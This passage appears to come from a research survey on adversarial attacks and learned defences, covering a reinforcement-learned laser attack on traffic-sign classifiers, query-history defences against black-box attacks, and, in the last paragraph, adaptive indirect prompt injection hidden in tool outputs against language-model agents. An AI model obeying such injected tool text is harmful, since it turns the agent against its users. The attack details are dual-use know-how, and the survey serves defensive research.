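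Movement also leaves the model itself unchanged. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* separates physical attacks from attacks on the model, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. More views might occasionally avoid the trigger, but the backdoor would remain.

### An attacker that adjusts to each view

A printed patch can't change as the camera moves. Sun, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, built a simulated attacker whose pattern can. It shines a laser beam across a traffic sign as a car approaches. The attack, ELA, works in three stages:

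1. A fixed roadside camera locates the approaching car. From the box around the car, a small network predicts where the sign will appear in the car's own camera and how its outline will be distorted.
2. A policy uses this prediction to choose the beam's slope, width and colour.
3. The laser projects the beam, and the process repeats for the next frame, starting from the previous settings.

The predicted outlines overlapped the true ones by 91% to 97%. Sun and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, the algorithm that trains Rein-EAD's camera movements. The policy received a bonus when the beam fooled the classifiers used in training. Otherwise it received a penalty based on their confidence, and each further adjustment of the beam added to the penalty. A second reward favoured narrow beams and wavelengths that a camera can record.

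The tests used four signs in CARLA, with 100 video frames for each, and three classifiers meant to be new to the attacker. Averaged over all the combinations, ELA fooled the classifier in 50% of frames, compared with 19% for a single fixed beam optimised with EoT. One of the three classifiers, GoogLeNet-V3, may not have been entirely new, since Sun and colleagues cite the same source for it as for Inception-v3, one of the training models. But ELA's advantage over the fixed beam was larger on the other two.

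Beams set by the trained policy fooled a classifier in 39% to 65% of frames, compared with at most 13% for beams with random settings. Each decision took between 0.13 and 0.22 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2 or 3 metres. Two earlier light attacks, which run a new search for each scene, took between half a second and 19 seconds.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on video instead of real vehicles, for safety reasons. They filmed someone holding a stop sign while the person with the camera walked forward, then added the beam to the footage. The attack fooled the classifier in 44% to 68% of frames, depending on the conditions, and did best at night. These results show that the policy can work on real footage, but not that a real laser would produce the same colours on a real sign in daylight.

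ELA was tested on ordinary classifiers that process one frame at a time, so its results don't show whether it would beat a defender like Rein-EAD. But it does undermine an assumption Rein-EAD relies on. Both Tsinghua papers model the attack as a single patch p for the whole episode, so a clean view stays clean. If the attacker can respond to each movement, a view that would have exposed a printed patch may be deceptive by the time the camera gets there.

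A beam that changes while the sign stays still is suspicious, and a defender that compares frames might notice it. Two cameras in different places would also make the attack harder, because the same beam would have to fool both at once.

### Defence by answering queries

A defender can also act without moving a camera. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, studied a defender that controls how an online classifier answers an attacker's queries. They also call this an active defence, but the defender uses the history of queries, rather than extra views of the object, to decide whether to answer truthfully.

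In these experiments, the attacker sees only the most likely label. It starts with a picture that already gets the wrong label, perhaps a real photograph of a ship, and gradually makes it more like a given photograph of a cat while keeping the label "ship". One attack, HSJA, repeatedly finds the boundary between the two labels, sends many slightly different pictures to estimate which way the boundary runs, and takes a step towards the cat. Another, BAGS, searches at random, and each picture it sends is a possible solution.

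Both attacks depend on truthful answers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defence against HSJA must therefore sometimes give a different answer, and must store earlier queries, since a single query from an attack can be identical to an innocent one. Their defence keeps a list of suspicious queries. A network trained to ignore noise and simple transformations maps each new picture to a point, with similar pictures close together. If the new point falls within a certain radius of the last suspicious one, the defence returns the second most likely label. It doesn't reject the query, because a rejection would reveal to the attacker that the defence had detected something.

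PPO trains both sides. The defender's policy sets the radius and is rewarded for catching attack queries and penalised for misleading innocent users. The attacker's policy sets the attack's search parameters, such as its step size. When adjusting these isn't enough, it also transforms the pictures to make successive queries look less alike. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this contest an Adversarial Markov Game. It resembles the POMDP of the camera defence, except that each player's observations depend partly on what the opponent does. In most experiments, the researchers froze one side while the other learned.

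The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each figure comes from 100 attacks of up to 5,000 queries. An attack succeeds if the final picture is close enough to the original and gets the wrong label.

| Defence | Attack | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 5 | 100 |
| None | Trained | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed radius | Standard | 0 | 7 |
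| Fixed radius | Trained | 93 | 85 |
| Trained, then frozen | Trained against it | 30 | 2 |
| Both learning, best result for the attacker | Both learning | 5 | 23 |
| Retrained against the frozen attack | Trained, then frozen | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed radius, the defence looked almost unbeatable until the attacker learned to respond. Training the defender restored most of the protection, and whichever side adapted last usually had the advantage. Accuracy on innocent users' pictures stayed within about 0.3 points of the undefended 91.7%. Adversarial training alone did not stop the stronger attack, HSJA, which still succeeded every time.

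The trained defence did not always work against a new attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested it against OARS, an existing method for making query attacks adaptive. The HSJA version of OARS succeeded 50% of the time against the frozen defence and 5% of the time after they retrained the defence against it. Their claim that the defence can fully withstand OARS is therefore only approximately true, and only after retraining.

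Rein-EAD's policy is also frozen after training, so an attacker who can query it repeatedly can treat it as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to search for its weaknesses. Retraining either defender during use would be difficult, because calculating the query defender's reward requires knowing which queries belong to an attack, and calculating Rein-EAD's requires the correct label.

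Query defence suits services that accept uploaded pictures, such as an online identity check. It is less useful at a physical gate, where 5,000 attempts at one minute each would take more than 80 hours. It also can't catch someone who computes the glasses on a substitute model and wears them once, because that attacker never sends the system a series of similar queries. The experiments cover two sets of small images and only one attack at a time, and training is not guaranteed to converge when both sides learn at once.

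*CoER* (2026) applies the same kind of game to language-model agents that use tools. The attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns (indirect prompt injection) and can write each new injection after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones. The agent's choice of tools determines where the attacker gets another chance, much as a camera's movements determine which views an attacker has to corrupt. When an attack fails, the defender's reward still depends on how well it completed the user's task, so it can't earn the full reward just by refusing to use its tools, even though that would keep it safe from these injections.
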